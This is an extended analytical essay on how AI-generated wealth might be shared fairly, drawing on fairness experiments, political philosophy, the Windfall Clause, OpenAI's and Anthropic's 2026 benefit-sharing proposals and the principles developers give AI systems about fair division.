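The public owned the oil in Alaska and Norway before any company arrived. Alaska owns the land under Prudhoe Bay, its largest oil field, and the Norwegian state owns the oil beneath its seabed, so companies paid for the right to extract it. AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a government that wanted a similar stake would have to tax the companies, buy shares or require shareholders to hand them over. Alaskans defend their dividend because they already have it, and shareholders would defend their wealth against a public claim for the same reason.

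It is also easier to decide who should share in oil wealth than in AI wealth. Alaskans qualify for the dividend by living in the state for a full calendar year and intending to stay. AI companies have users in almost every country, and the people whose writing trained their models are just as widely spread. A national fund would have to leave most of them out, and a global fund would have to decide where each person counts as a resident.

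Alaska can pay a noticeable dividend because it has so few people. Sharing this year's $4.0 billion draw among 340 million Americans would give each about $12. To pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5 percent draw, a fund would need about $6.8 trillion.

Alaska and Norway also reduced their risk by investing their income from oil sold at market prices in thousands of companies and other assets, so a fall in the oil price now does limited damage to their savings. A fund that received half the stock of a few AI companies would be far less diversified, and its value would depend on profits that several of those companies have yet to make. It could spread the risk by selling shares, but selling so many at once would push down the price. If it kept them, the dividend could shrink or disappear in a year when AI disappointed investors.

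## Should what people call fair decide what is fair?

Even if every poll found a large majority for giving the public half of the AI companies' stock, someone could still ask whether the majority was right. Polls measure what people believe is fair. Concluding from those beliefs how the money ought to be divided takes an extra premise about why the beliefs should count, and philosophers disagree about that premise.

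### From opinion to justice

The Oxford political philosopher David Miller, in *Doing Political Philosophy* (2022), argues that a theory of justice has to take ordinary people's beliefs seriously. One of his reasons is that philosophers have no special access to the truth. They consult their own intuitions and arrive at conflicting theories. They are also more liberal than the public. In 1999, 80 percent of academic philosophers called themselves liberal, compared with 18 percent of Americans.

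Philosophers may also adjust their intuitions to fit theories they already hold. Miller's example is desert, the idea that people should get what their abilities or performance have earned them. Few political philosophers give desert a basic role, although it is central to how most people think about fair shares. In the 60-country study, spectators gave far more weight to performance than to the cost of redistribution, which supports Miller's claim about the public.

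Miller's other reason is practical. He thinks political philosophy should give people reasons to keep or change their institutions, and people can't act on reasons that make no sense to them.

Miller doesn't want to settle justice by poll. People's answers to specific questions often rest on factual mistakes, so he looks for the principles behind them. Many people believe that success should depend on ability and effort, regardless of who your parents are, and also that parents should be free to leave their money to their children. These beliefs conflict, because an inheritance can pay for a new business or support someone through the early years of an acting career. Miller mentions one compromise, which is to give every young adult a modest sum of capital. People might never have thought of that policy, but it would rest on things they already believe. Similarly, a public fund of AI shares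 could be justified to people who believe both that good work deserves a reward and that AI was built on everyone's knowledge.

Adam Swift's *Public Opinion and Political Philosophy* (1999) separates three roles that public opinion could play: giving philosophers ideas to consider, limiting what is feasible, or being part of what makes a principle just. Swift rejects the third role, so in his view majority support for a 70 percent income tax would not make the tax just. But he accepts that theorists should consider what people think, and what they could reasonably come to think, because a policy may also need to be legitimate and workable.

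Anyone who gives opinion the larger role in deciding what is just will find it hard to say what was wrong with slavery in societies that widely accepted it. Baderin, Busen and colleagues (2018), in *Who cares what the people think?*, put this and other objections to Miller, who replied in the same article. Miller could say that supporters of slavery were biased, and that only corrected opinions count. Alice Baderin answers with an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch. If the time were whatever a watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and there would be no reason to keep its battery charged. Likewise, correcting people's opinions about justice makes sense only if those opinions can be mistaken.

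Miller replies that he is reconstructing what people would believe if they thought their position through logically and consistently. That explains why he removes contradictions from their views, but a society could accept slavery without contradicting itself.

Another problem with sharing AI wealth worldwide is that people in different countries disagree about what is fair. In the 60-country study, most people in China counted as libertarians and most Canadians as meritocrats. If opinion made a division just, a lottery winner could fairly keep the whole prize in China but not in Canada. Some people might accept that, but opinion still wouldn't settle how to divide money between the two countries, because none of the three fairness views has a majority worldwide.

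Miller's point about philosophers' biases still holds despite these objections. Even if popular opinion doesn't make anything just, philosophers who ignore it have only their own judgments to go on, which are a small and unrepresentative sample. The economists Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert defend the systematic study of popular judgments in *Empirical Social Choice* (2012), a book about questionnaire experiments on justice. They use majority answers to test theories that economists might otherwise build on unchecked assumptions, but they don't treat those answers as proof.

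### Grapefruit and avocados

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards. Most respondents were young applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, and each answered one version of the question.

In the version about needs, the men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either. In the version about tastes, Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In the version about beliefs, Jones thinks a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none, Smith thinks each contains 50, and nobody knows who is right.

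| Jones gets | Smith gets | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 2% | 35% | 7% |

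The numbers describing Jones and Smith are the same in all three versions, but the answers are very different. To see what people were choosing between, suppose that Smith gets all the avocados and Jones gets *g* grapefruit. If Smith gets *c* milligrams from each piece of fruit, Jones's benefit is 100*g* and Smith's is *c*(24 − *g*). The two are equal when

g = 24c / (100 + c)

With *c* at 50, *g* is 8 and each man gets 800 milligrams. That was the overwhelming choice when the numbers described needs. The total benefit is

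24c + (100 − c)g

which rises with every grapefruit that goes to Jones as long as *c* is below 100. The highest total therefore requires giving him all 12, the most common choice when the numbers described tastes.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then lowered *c* to 20 for new groups of people. Equal benefit now left Jones only 4 grapefruit. In the needs version, where Smith had a poor metabolism, 82 percent again chose equal benefit. In the tastes version, where he had a weak appetite, only 6 percent did, and 47 percent gave Jones all the grapefruit.

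This is a problem for any formula based only on how much each person benefits, because it must give the same answer in both versions. Yaari and Bar-Hillel checked nine such formulas, including the highest total, the best result for the worse-off person and several models of bargaining, and none distinguished needs from tastes. With *c* at 20, the best-matching formula of this kind would give Jones 4 grapefruit, which matches 82 percent of answers in one version and 6 percent in the other, or 44 percent on average. A rule that also depended on why the men benefited differently could match 64.5 percent on average.

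Adding the labels "need" and "taste" to the formula doesn't solve the problem, because real claims don't come with labels. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention a sculptor whose claim to expensive materials could be based on need, taste or productivity. A laid-off illustrator's request that an AI fund pay for a degree in architecture is hard to classify for the same reason.

People's support for dividing by need had limits. When Smith absorbed only 9.1 milligrams from each piece of fruit, giving Smith and Jones equal benefit left Jones with 2 grapefruit, and only 38 percent of 52 people chose that division. Respondents in the Global Dialogues survey who wanted an AI fund to serve the poorest regions first might also hesitate if that took most of the money from everyone else.

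Beliefs matter for dividing AI wealth because so much of it is share value, and people disagree about what the shares will be worth. Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked 62 people how to divide a $1,000 estate between two brothers, one of whom firmly believed it was worth $1,200 and the other $800. The brothers weren't on speaking terms and would never compare what they received. Just over half of respondents gave each brother $500. The rest gave $600 to the first and $400 to the second, so that each would think he had received half.

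Respondents had five minutes at the end of an entrance exam, so some may have looked for the correct answer instead of the fair one. But economists and graduate students gave almost the same answers to the needs version. Another group of economists, who had several weeks to consider the beliefs version, also gave similar answers.

A utilitarian, who thinks the right division is the one that produces the most total benefit, can still reply that the 82 percent are wrong. The results count against that theory only if people's judgments are evidence about justice.

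### Reasons to distrust the answers

The utilitarian Peter Singer argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that many moral judgments deserve little trust. Most people say it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it, although both acts kill one person to save five. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors evolved with violence at close range but without switches, so we are horrified by pushing somebody but not by pulling a lever. He thinks that if the reaction comes from evolution in this way, it is little evidence of what is right.

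The same argument could apply to fairness. People who lived in small bands probably gained from resenting anyone who ate without helping to find food, and that instinct may be a poor guide to dividing AI wealth among 8 billion strangers. But the argument can't apply to every judgment, because then there would be nothing left to reason from. Singer keeps the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, which he regards as a product of reason. Miller could ask why the judgment that people should get what they have earned isn't a product of reason too.

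Self-interest is a simpler reason to doubt that popular views should decide what is fair, and fairness experiments have documented it well. Miller accepts that people's views of fair pay depend partly on their own position and their wish to justify it. He would discount those views and look at what people say when they have nothing at stake, as spectator experiments do. But almost everyone polled about AI dividends has something to gain or lose from them.

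Bias can also distort people's beliefs about facts. Baderin describes an experiment in which participants read about a man who left a restaurant without paying. Some read that he rushed off after hearing that his daughter had been in an accident, and others that he liked to steal when he could. A week later, those who had read about the thief remembered a higher bill. People who already resent AI billionaires may be quicker to believe that the billionaires were merely lucky.

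Miller's search for the principles underlying people's judgments has a problem if people reach the judgments first and find principles to defend them afterwards. In a British study that Baderin cites, participants often opposed inheritance tax on the grounds that the money came from a lifetime of hard work. When the researchers pointed out that the heirs had not worked for it, participants looked for another objection instead of reconsidering. They seem to have been more committed to opposing the tax than to any principle they gave for opposing it.

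Answers can also depend on the wording of a question, as the AI polls showed. The gap between needs and tastes in the fruit problem might be only another wording effect, since the numbers are the same in both versions. One way to check is to show people both versions and ask whether they stand by their different answers. Most would probably do so, saying that a poor metabolism is a better reason for extra fruit than a weak appetite. But few would say that taking half of a company's stock becomes fairer when the question doesn't name the senator who proposed it.

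### Making judgments and principles fit

Asking whether people stand by an answer is part of a method that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes it as moving back and forth between principles and considered judgments, revising either until they support each other.

Someone might begin with the judgment that Jones should get 8 grapefruit and adopt the principle that everyone should benefit equally. The principle still seems right when Smith absorbs 20 milligrams. At 9.1 milligrams, it leaves Jones with almost nothing. She can either keep the principle and decide that her sympathy for Jones was misplaced, or change it, perhaps by guaranteeing him a minimum. In the version about tastes, she may decide that the principle applies only to needs.

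The argument that AI wealth belongs to everyone because it rests on shared knowledge can go through the same process. Plumbers rely on shared knowledge too, so the argument also applies to their wages. Anyone who wants to exempt plumbers has to find a relevant difference between them and AI companies, or accept that the public has a weaker claim to the companies' wealth.

Reflective equilibrium partly answers Singer. An intuition that turns out to depend on an irrelevant detail can be dropped, but nobody has to give up a judgment merely because evolution helped produce it. The method can't guarantee a true result, because a slaveholder whose beliefs were all consistent could also reach equilibrium. Some philosophers try to reduce that risk by also considering rival principles and broader theories, such as theories about what people are like.

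Most philosophers who use reflective equilibrium consult only their own judgments. Baderin thinks the public should supply the judgments about cases, because a philosopher's reaction to a case may already reflect a theory. She would leave the principles to philosophers, whereas Miller looks for principles in public opinion. If Baderin is right, experiments in which people divide particular sums will help a theory of AI wealth more than polls about general statements such as "AI belongs to humanity".

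### Choosing a principle without knowing one's place

Rawls also suggested a way to remove self-interest. He imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in it they would occupy. He thought they would choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, a rule he called the difference principle. The economist John Harsanyi had imagined a similar choice and concluded that people would choose whatever benefited the group most overall.

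Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, blamed this disagreement on the method. They argued that a single philosopher can't predict what people with different lives would agree on after a discussion, so they ran the discussion as an experiment. Small groups of students considered several principles for distributing income and tried to agree unanimously on one. The principle they chose affected their pay, but they did not know in advance which income they would draw.

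These invented societies show how the principles differ. Each income goes to a third of the population.

| Society | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| B | $15,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| C | $20,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 |

Maximising average income leads to A, and the difference principle leads to C. Most groups chose neither principle. They preferred the highest average income with a guaranteed floor, which means A if the floor is $10,000, B if it is $15,000 and C if it is $20,000. So the groups' agreement on the principle does little to determine the distribution until they also agree on the floor.

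Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) repeated the experiment with Polish students. Most groups again reached a consensus, and again they did not choose Rawls's difference principle. The two studies are good evidence against the prediction that real people would choose it for incomes.

The students' choices are weaker evidence about what is fair. *Biases in choices about fairness* (2015) explains that choosing without knowing one's place is equivalent to choosing a gamble, so a cautious person will want a high floor even if she cares nothing for the poor. Rawls thought extreme caution was reasonable because people's whole lives were at stake, but these students risked only an experimenter's payment. The need for unanimity may also have favoured a compromise, and a floor combined with a high average lies between the positions of Rawls and Harsanyi. It is just as difficult to separate fairness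 from caution when the method is used for other questions, such as which principles AI systems should follow.

In *Choosing Justice in Experimental Democracies with Production*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1990) tested whether a principle that people accept in ignorance loses its appeal once they know what they earn and how much tax they pay. Students worked, then paid taxes or received transfers under a redistributive principle. The experience did not reduce overall acceptance of the principle, particularly among students who had helped to choose it. Those students also became significantly more productive during the experiment, especially if they received transfers, while students who had no say in the rules did not.

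### Three uses of public judgment

People's judgments about how to divide AI wealth can serve as evidence of what is just, as a condition for a division to be legitimate, or as a forecast of what people will accept. Each use requires a different kind of evidence.

The best evidence of what is fair comes from the judgments of people who have nothing to gain, know the relevant facts and give the same answer when the question is reworded. Their reasons matter more than how many of them agree, because a minority can be right. Participants in spectator experiments have nothing to gain, but nobody has yet used these experiments to compare the claims of AI shareholders with those of the people whose work trained the models. The poll on the stock transfer is much weaker evidence, because respondents could expect to benefit and heard no objections.

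People may also judge gross unfairness more reliably than they judge which division is ideal. Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out that readers anywhere can see the injustice in forcing a peasant to sell his child to buy aspirin for his sick wife. Public judgment might therefore rule out some divisions of AI wealth, such as one that left displaced workers destitute, without identifying the best one.

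Legitimacy concerns the people who would have to live under a policy, so researchers can't set those people's interests aside. Miller borrows a test from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that a political order must give those it coerces adequate reasons to accept it. Majority support alone doesn't show that a policy passes. Researchers would have to ask those who would lose under the policy, including shareholders, why they object, and find out whether any justification connects with what they already believe. They would also want to know whether people had a say in the decision. Williams excluded beliefs that people hold only because the power in question coerced them into holding them. One could extend this to exclude opinions that an AI company's own chatbot had spread, if the company cited them to defend its fortune.

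Researchers who want to forecast votes, by contrast, should leave bias and misinformation in the data, because both affect how people vote. They need a representative sample, a question that mentions the cost, and if possible evidence of what people have done. Alaska's votes on its dividend are better evidence for a forecast than experiments with impartial spectators. If a forecast showed that Americans would reject a global AI fund, the fund's designers might have to start with a smaller one, even if people in other countries had a just claim to more.

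## What have AI developers promised, and how does it compare with public judgment?

Some AI developers have promised, before any law requires it, to share part of their AI wealth with people outside the company. Before the current AI boom, researchers at Oxford had worked out what such a benefit-sharing commitment might look like.

### A promise made before the money arrives

Under the Windfall Clause, a company would sign a contract to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever became enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest illustrative brackets for that share, which work like income tax bands.

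| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives nothing from the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion) and 20 percent of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10 percent of its profit. For any company in the third bracket, the average share given away is

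A = 0.2 − 0.191/*p*

where *p* is the profit as a percentage of world output. The company gives about 10 percent when *p* is 2 and 18 percent when *p* is 10.

Today's companies would owe very little. If world output is $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $200 billion would owe 1 percent of the $80 billion above the threshold, which is $800 million, or 0.4 percent of its profit. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

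The clause appeals to companies because it costs little to sign early. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion and would then owe $488 billion every year. Discounting at 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. The standard formula gives about $1.1 billion on the same assumptions, which is still affordable for a large company. They argue that American courts would allow such a contract because judges assess a decision by what was reasonable when directors made it. For example, the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, a year in which the company had been valued at $100 million, were normal pay at the time, even though they later earned him more than $5.3 billion and looked excessive.

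The same reasoning makes the clause less attractive to the leading developers now. If a company's chance of enormous profits rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, the clause's expected cost rises tenfold, and further if the profits are likely to come sooner.

### The offers in December 2026

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed the public fund that Sam Altman outlined in April. According to *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*, an online summary of the paper, AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and a national body would manage the fund. The fund would invest in a mix of long-term assets, including AI firms, and every American citizen would have a direct stake in it. OpenAI also recommended lower taxes on wages and higher taxes on corporate income, capital gains and automated labour.

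These are recommendations to the US government, so they don't commit OpenAI to anything until Congress acts. OpenAI has kept a smaller promise, to support people who test and challenge its ideas. In August it awarded grants to 14 projects led by independent organisations (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further by offering its own shares. In October, its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5 percent of them, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so 5 percent would have been worth about $48 billion, or $142 for each American and $6 for each person in the world.

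The growth rule can be read two ways. Each 50 percent increase could be measured from the previous step, so the second step comes when the company is worth 2.25 times the baseline. Or each could be measured from the original baseline, so the second step comes at twice the baseline.

| Company's value compared with the baseline | Largest possible stake if increases compound | Largest possible stake if each step is half the baseline |
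|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 7% | 9% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |

The difference hardly matters now but would be worth trillions of dollars if the company grew tenfold.

It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the fund. On October 21, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company still needed their approval and had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. An Associated Press story of November 13, published as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), described the 5 percent as pledged, which doesn't settle whether stockholders had voted. Anthropic went public a week later at $83 a share.

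Anthropic's founders could probably win a shareholder vote held after the company's listing. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote through a special share (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint new trustees, elects the other four. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

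Anthropic says the fund could make large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to specific groups, and gives helping workers affected by AI as an example. It chose a wholly owned company over a charity so that the fund could switch between forms of giving. But a company that moves its own shares into a subsidiary it fully owns hasn't given anything away yet. The public gains only when the subsidiary gives the shares, or the money from selling them, to someone outside the company.

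Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges would together commit about 20 percent of its shares to public benefit. The founders have separately promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Most of the 20 percent therefore depends on pledges made outside the fund, by people who may favor very different causes.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June would take far more. It would take half of each company's stock, which for Anthropic would be worth about $483 billion at its May valuation. Companies would give up shares rather than cash, leaving them money for chips and data centres but reducing existing shareholders' stakes. For Anthropic's own fund to reach 50 percent, the board would have to add 2 percent 23 times. That would require the company's value to grow about 12-fold on the more generous reading of the rule and more than 11,000-fold on the other.

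### Five choices

Anyone who designs such a scheme has to choose its size, its recipients, what they receive, when they receive it and who makes the decisions.

| | Windfall Clause | OpenAI's proposed fund | Anthropic's fund | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 50% of additional profit | Partly financed by AI companies | 5% of shares, possibly more | 50% of shares |
| Recipients | Humanity, especially people harmed by AI | American citizens | Not yet named | The American public |
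| Form | Depends on the distributor | A stake in a fund | Donations or direct payments | Shares in a public fund |
| Timing | Once profits pass 0.1% of world output | Long-term investment | 5% at the start, more with growth | One transfer |
| Who decides | A separate distributor | National managers | Anthropic, unless it gives up control | Congress, through the law |

Polls can't establish the right percentage. The 69 percent of Americans who backed a transfer of half the stock were asked about that one figure, and they might have backed 20 percent just as readily or found it too little. Spectator experiments can't establish it either. In those experiments, people worldwide gave the worker who started with nothing about 32 percent of the bonus after a lottery and 16 percent after a contest of performance. Both shares are well above 5 percent, but the two workers had done the same task and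 paid no tax on the bonus. Shareholders and the public have contributed in different ways, and governments already tax AI companies and their employees. Showing that many people find 5 percent low would require asking them.

There is better evidence on who people think should receive the wealth. In the Global Dialogues survey, the most common reason for sharing it was that AI draws on shared human knowledge, which supports a claim by people everywhere. OpenAI's proposal and the Sanders bill are both limited to the United States. Many Americans favoured a similarly limited idea, that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines. Anthropic's example of displaced workers fits the second most common reason, compensation for lost jobs. Most Global Dialogues respondents also wanted to help the poorest regions first, which none of the four schemes would do. The respondents were mostly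 young internet users, and many lived in countries that would gain.

Anthropic's wish to keep both cash and services as options is reasonable, because people's preferences between them depend heavily on who would deliver them. Americans tend to prefer jobs to payments as a response to job loss, so a fund that gave displaced workers only cash would leave out something Americans say they want. Wage insurance or paid training might come closer to that preference.

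Few researchers have asked people when the money should be spent. Tanzanians who discussed gas revenue for two days still wanted to spend it soon, but nobody asked them about shares that might rise or collapse. If Anthropic's $48 billion grew by 10 percent a year, the fund would have about $125 billion after ten years. If the shares lost half their value, it would have $24 billion. People who expect to lose their jobs next year can't afford to wait, but those who want a permanent dividend have good reason to.

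The public's views on who should decide conflict most with Anthropic's present plan. Global Dialogues respondents wanted a worldwide fund to have a large representative council, though not necessarily an elected one. They were asked about a fund's council, so their answers don't show how people would feel about a company choosing who receives its own money. Some may think a donor is entitled to choose, but those who believe the public already owns part of the wealth would probably disagree.

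### Do the people who set the terms judge as the public does?

Company leaders and their investors decide how much to offer, and their ideas about fairness may differ from those of the people who would receive the money. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* provides some evidence on this. Preuss and colleagues had 271 Cornell MBA students divide $6 between pairs of workers. Because the study took place during compulsory classes, it didn't attract only students interested in fairness.

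| | MBA students | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented inequality after a coin toss | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Implemented inequality after a contest of performance | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Increase when half of any money moved is lost | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The first two figures for the public combine four American samples, and the third comes from one. The students hardly differed from the public when performance decided the winner. They left more inequality when a coin toss decided, but this difference was not statistically significant in two of the four samples, so it partly depends on which sample the students are compared with.

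The clearest difference is in the response to cost. When moving a dollar destroyed half of it, the students' average corresponds to a split of about $4.15 and $0.92, with the rest lost. Undergraduate business students at the same university reacted almost as strongly.

Forty-four percent of the MBA students fitted none of the three fairness views. Many of them gave some money to the loser of a coin toss but let the winner keep more than half. An AI founder who thought this way could admit that luck played a large part in the company's success and still see nothing wrong with keeping most of the proceeds.

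Being rich does not explain the results. In another study, Americans in the top 5 percent by income or wealth left an inequality of 0.27 after a coin toss, about the same as the public. Business training may have changed the students' judgment, or people who already thought this way may have chosen business school.

AI founders differ from MBA students, and some have promised to give away most of their money. But generous founders may still disagree with the public about how large a fund should be or what rules it should follow. If boards resemble MBA students, a small offer could seem fair to the boards and stingy to almost everyone else.

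### Objections to the offers

A company might share its wealth to protect itself from regulation. O'Keefe and colleagues, whose research OpenAI helped fund, list this among the reasons for a firm to sign the Windfall Clause. They say governments might hesitate to tax or seize a company that had promised to share its profits, partly because the people who expected to benefit would object. When OpenAI released its proposals in April, Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that critics saw them as cover for "regulatory nihilism".

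Anthropic has said that none of the shares in its fund will pay for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. That removes the most direct way to buy influence, but recipients can defend a company without being paid to lobby, much as Alaskans have protected their dividend for decades.

Public ownership has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a new safety rule cut Anthropic's $965 billion value by a tenth. A public fund with half the shares would lose about $48 billion, and every voter with a stake in it would have a reason to oppose the rule. A fund with 5 percent would lose less than $5 billion. A diversified fund, as OpenAI proposes, would weaken the incentive to oppose such rules by spreading the money over many industries. Having one agency write safety rules and another manage the shares would also weaken it.

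Compulsory transfers may deter investment, and the size of the effect depends on whether investors expect more of them. Suppose someone can put $100 into a company that has a one-in-five chance of being worth $600 and otherwise fails. The expected value is $120. If investors are certain that the government will take half the shares of any successful company, the expected value falls to $60 and nobody invests. If they think there is a one-in-four chance of this, the expected value is $105, and some will still invest. A tax that really was one-time, on companies that already exist, would not reduce the reward for new investment. But a government that had imposed one would find it hard to convince investors that it wouldn't impose another.

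A 5 percent transfer would reduce the $120 only to $114. Anthropic's listing is weak evidence that investors would accept this. The company had announced its fund a month earlier, and its shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, above the offer price, though investors may have doubted that the fund would ever give much away. They would have looked closely at a 50 percent transfer. Leading developers need outside money more than most companies. Zinner reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure.

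A national fund also leaves out most of the people affected. OpenAI says that a billion people use ChatGPT. Even if every American were among them, about 660 million users would live in other countries and receive nothing from a fund for American citizens. Supporters of national funds can reply that governments can tax companies at home and have a duty to their own citizens, and that a smaller fund is better than none when no global fund exists. O'Keefe and colleagues see the exclusion of people abroad as one of the best arguments for a private commitment, because a company can send money across borders without persuading a majority of voters. They do not oppose taxation, and suggest that a contract could release firms from their promise if the combined burden of taxes and donations became unreasonable.

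The remaining objection is that nobody can enforce a vague pledge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that promise to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Experts told the Associated Press that the company still has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes expensive.

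For example, the board would break no promise if it decided not to add the extra 2 percent after the company's value doubled. The public can't count on those shares, because the board may withhold them for any reason. There is a case for this discretion, since a company short of cash may need to sell new shares to survive, and a rigid rule could make that harder.

Under the Windfall Clause, the organisation that distributes the money would be a party to the contract, so it could sue a company that didn't pay. The amount owed would be calculated from the company's accounts and an official estimate of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues also want companies to make small payments before they earn windfall profits, partly because a court could treat these as evidence that the company meant to be bound by the contract. They admit that a determined company might still use accounting tricks or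 refuse to pay.

### How a developer could use the evidence

A developer could start by publishing its reason for sharing wealth. If the reason is that AI displaces workers, people can check whether the money reaches those workers and ask why an illustrator in Manila should receive less help than one in Chicago. If the reason is that AI is built on everyone's knowledge, the developer would need to justify a fund that serves only one country. Anthropic's announcement suggests the reason is lost jobs but doesn't rule out other purposes, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a particular donation would fit.

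People outside the company should choose the recipients. Even a well-meaning developer would be tempted to favour causes that help its reputation or business. As Drucker's experiment suggested, people with a head start may also be poor judges of how much they owe. The company could irrevocably transfer the shares to a separate body whose members it cannot appoint or dismiss. That body could begin with experts and add a representative council as it grew, as Global Dialogues respondents preferred. The company would still decide how many shares to give, so the offer could still be too small.

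Before setting the terms of a fund, a developer could test them in several countries. Researchers would randomly show people different versions, with 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent of the shares, and ask whether each was fair. Other versions would change who received the money or who chose the recipients. Each would state the likely payment per person and the main argument against the plan. About 400 respondents per version in each country would usually be enough to detect a difference of 10 points in support. Five versions in five countries would need 10,000 people, fewer than took part in Fabre's survey of high-income countries. The study would cost a tiny part of the $200 million Anthropic has already committed to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers.

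The survey should include countries where most people accept gains from luck, countries where most don't, and poor countries that have no large AI company. It could also tell respondents in the company's home country that a global fund would leave less for them, and measure how much of their support remains. If the answers differed sharply between countries, the developer could give each country a fixed amount and let local councils choose between cash and services. The developer should also ask an outside body to decide how much each country gets.

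## How should the evidence shape the rules given to AI systems?

Developers also have to decide what their AI systems should do when a question of fair shares comes up in ordinary use. Two brothers might ask a chatbot how to split their mother's estate when one of them nursed her for years. A company might have an AI system divide a bonus pool among its staff. A voter might ask a chatbot whether a tax on AI companies would be fair, a question in which the chatbot's developer has a financial stake.

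A good rule for one of these situations may be bad for another. The brothers can ignore the advice, but the staff may have no say in their bonuses. Answering the voter's question moves no money, though chatbots that give similar answers to millions of voters could affect an election.

### What developers' written principles ask for

Some developers publish a value specification, the written principles they train an AI system to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists fairness, justice and equality among many values for Claude to weigh, without ranking them. On political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer opinions, as a professional who serves the public would. Where ethical traditions conflict, it wants Claude to lean towards compromise and terms that many kinds of people could accept. Since early 2024, Anthropic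 has trained its models to discuss politics objectively and avoid strong partisan stances.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the company's value specification, the Model Spec. It is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant social norms.

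Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that bears on fair division. In it, OpenAI warns that a model weakens people's agency when it substitutes its own judgment for theirs about what they want or how society should develop. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March, OpenAI explains that its goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own, because the company would then be settling moral questions for everyone.

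These principles work fairly well for the brothers and the voter. A chatbot can explain to the brothers why one of them might deserve more, and it can give the voter the best arguments on each side. The principles help much less with the bonus pool, because the system has to produce a number for each employee. An egalitarian and a meritocrat would carry out a manager's instruction to "divide this fairly" differently. Social norms don't settle the matter either, because they differ between countries and often between two people in the same office.

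The system also has no neutral division to use as a default. An equal split seems neutral to an egalitarian, but a libertarian would see it as taking money from whoever had it first. Leaving the money where it is seems neutral to the libertarian but not to the egalitarian.

### How language models divide money

A model given no rule will still divide the money somehow, so its default behavior matters. *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei and colleagues, 2024) compared how versions of ChatGPT and tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries played the dictator game and other classic games. Where the chatbots differed from typical players, they tended to be more generous and cooperative.

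The researchers estimated that the chatbots acted as if they were maximising the average of their own and their partner's payoffs. That rule can't predict how much a player will give in the dictator game, because the average payoff from dividing $10 is $5 however the money is split. Something else must determine the split, perhaps the many texts that describe an equal split as fair.

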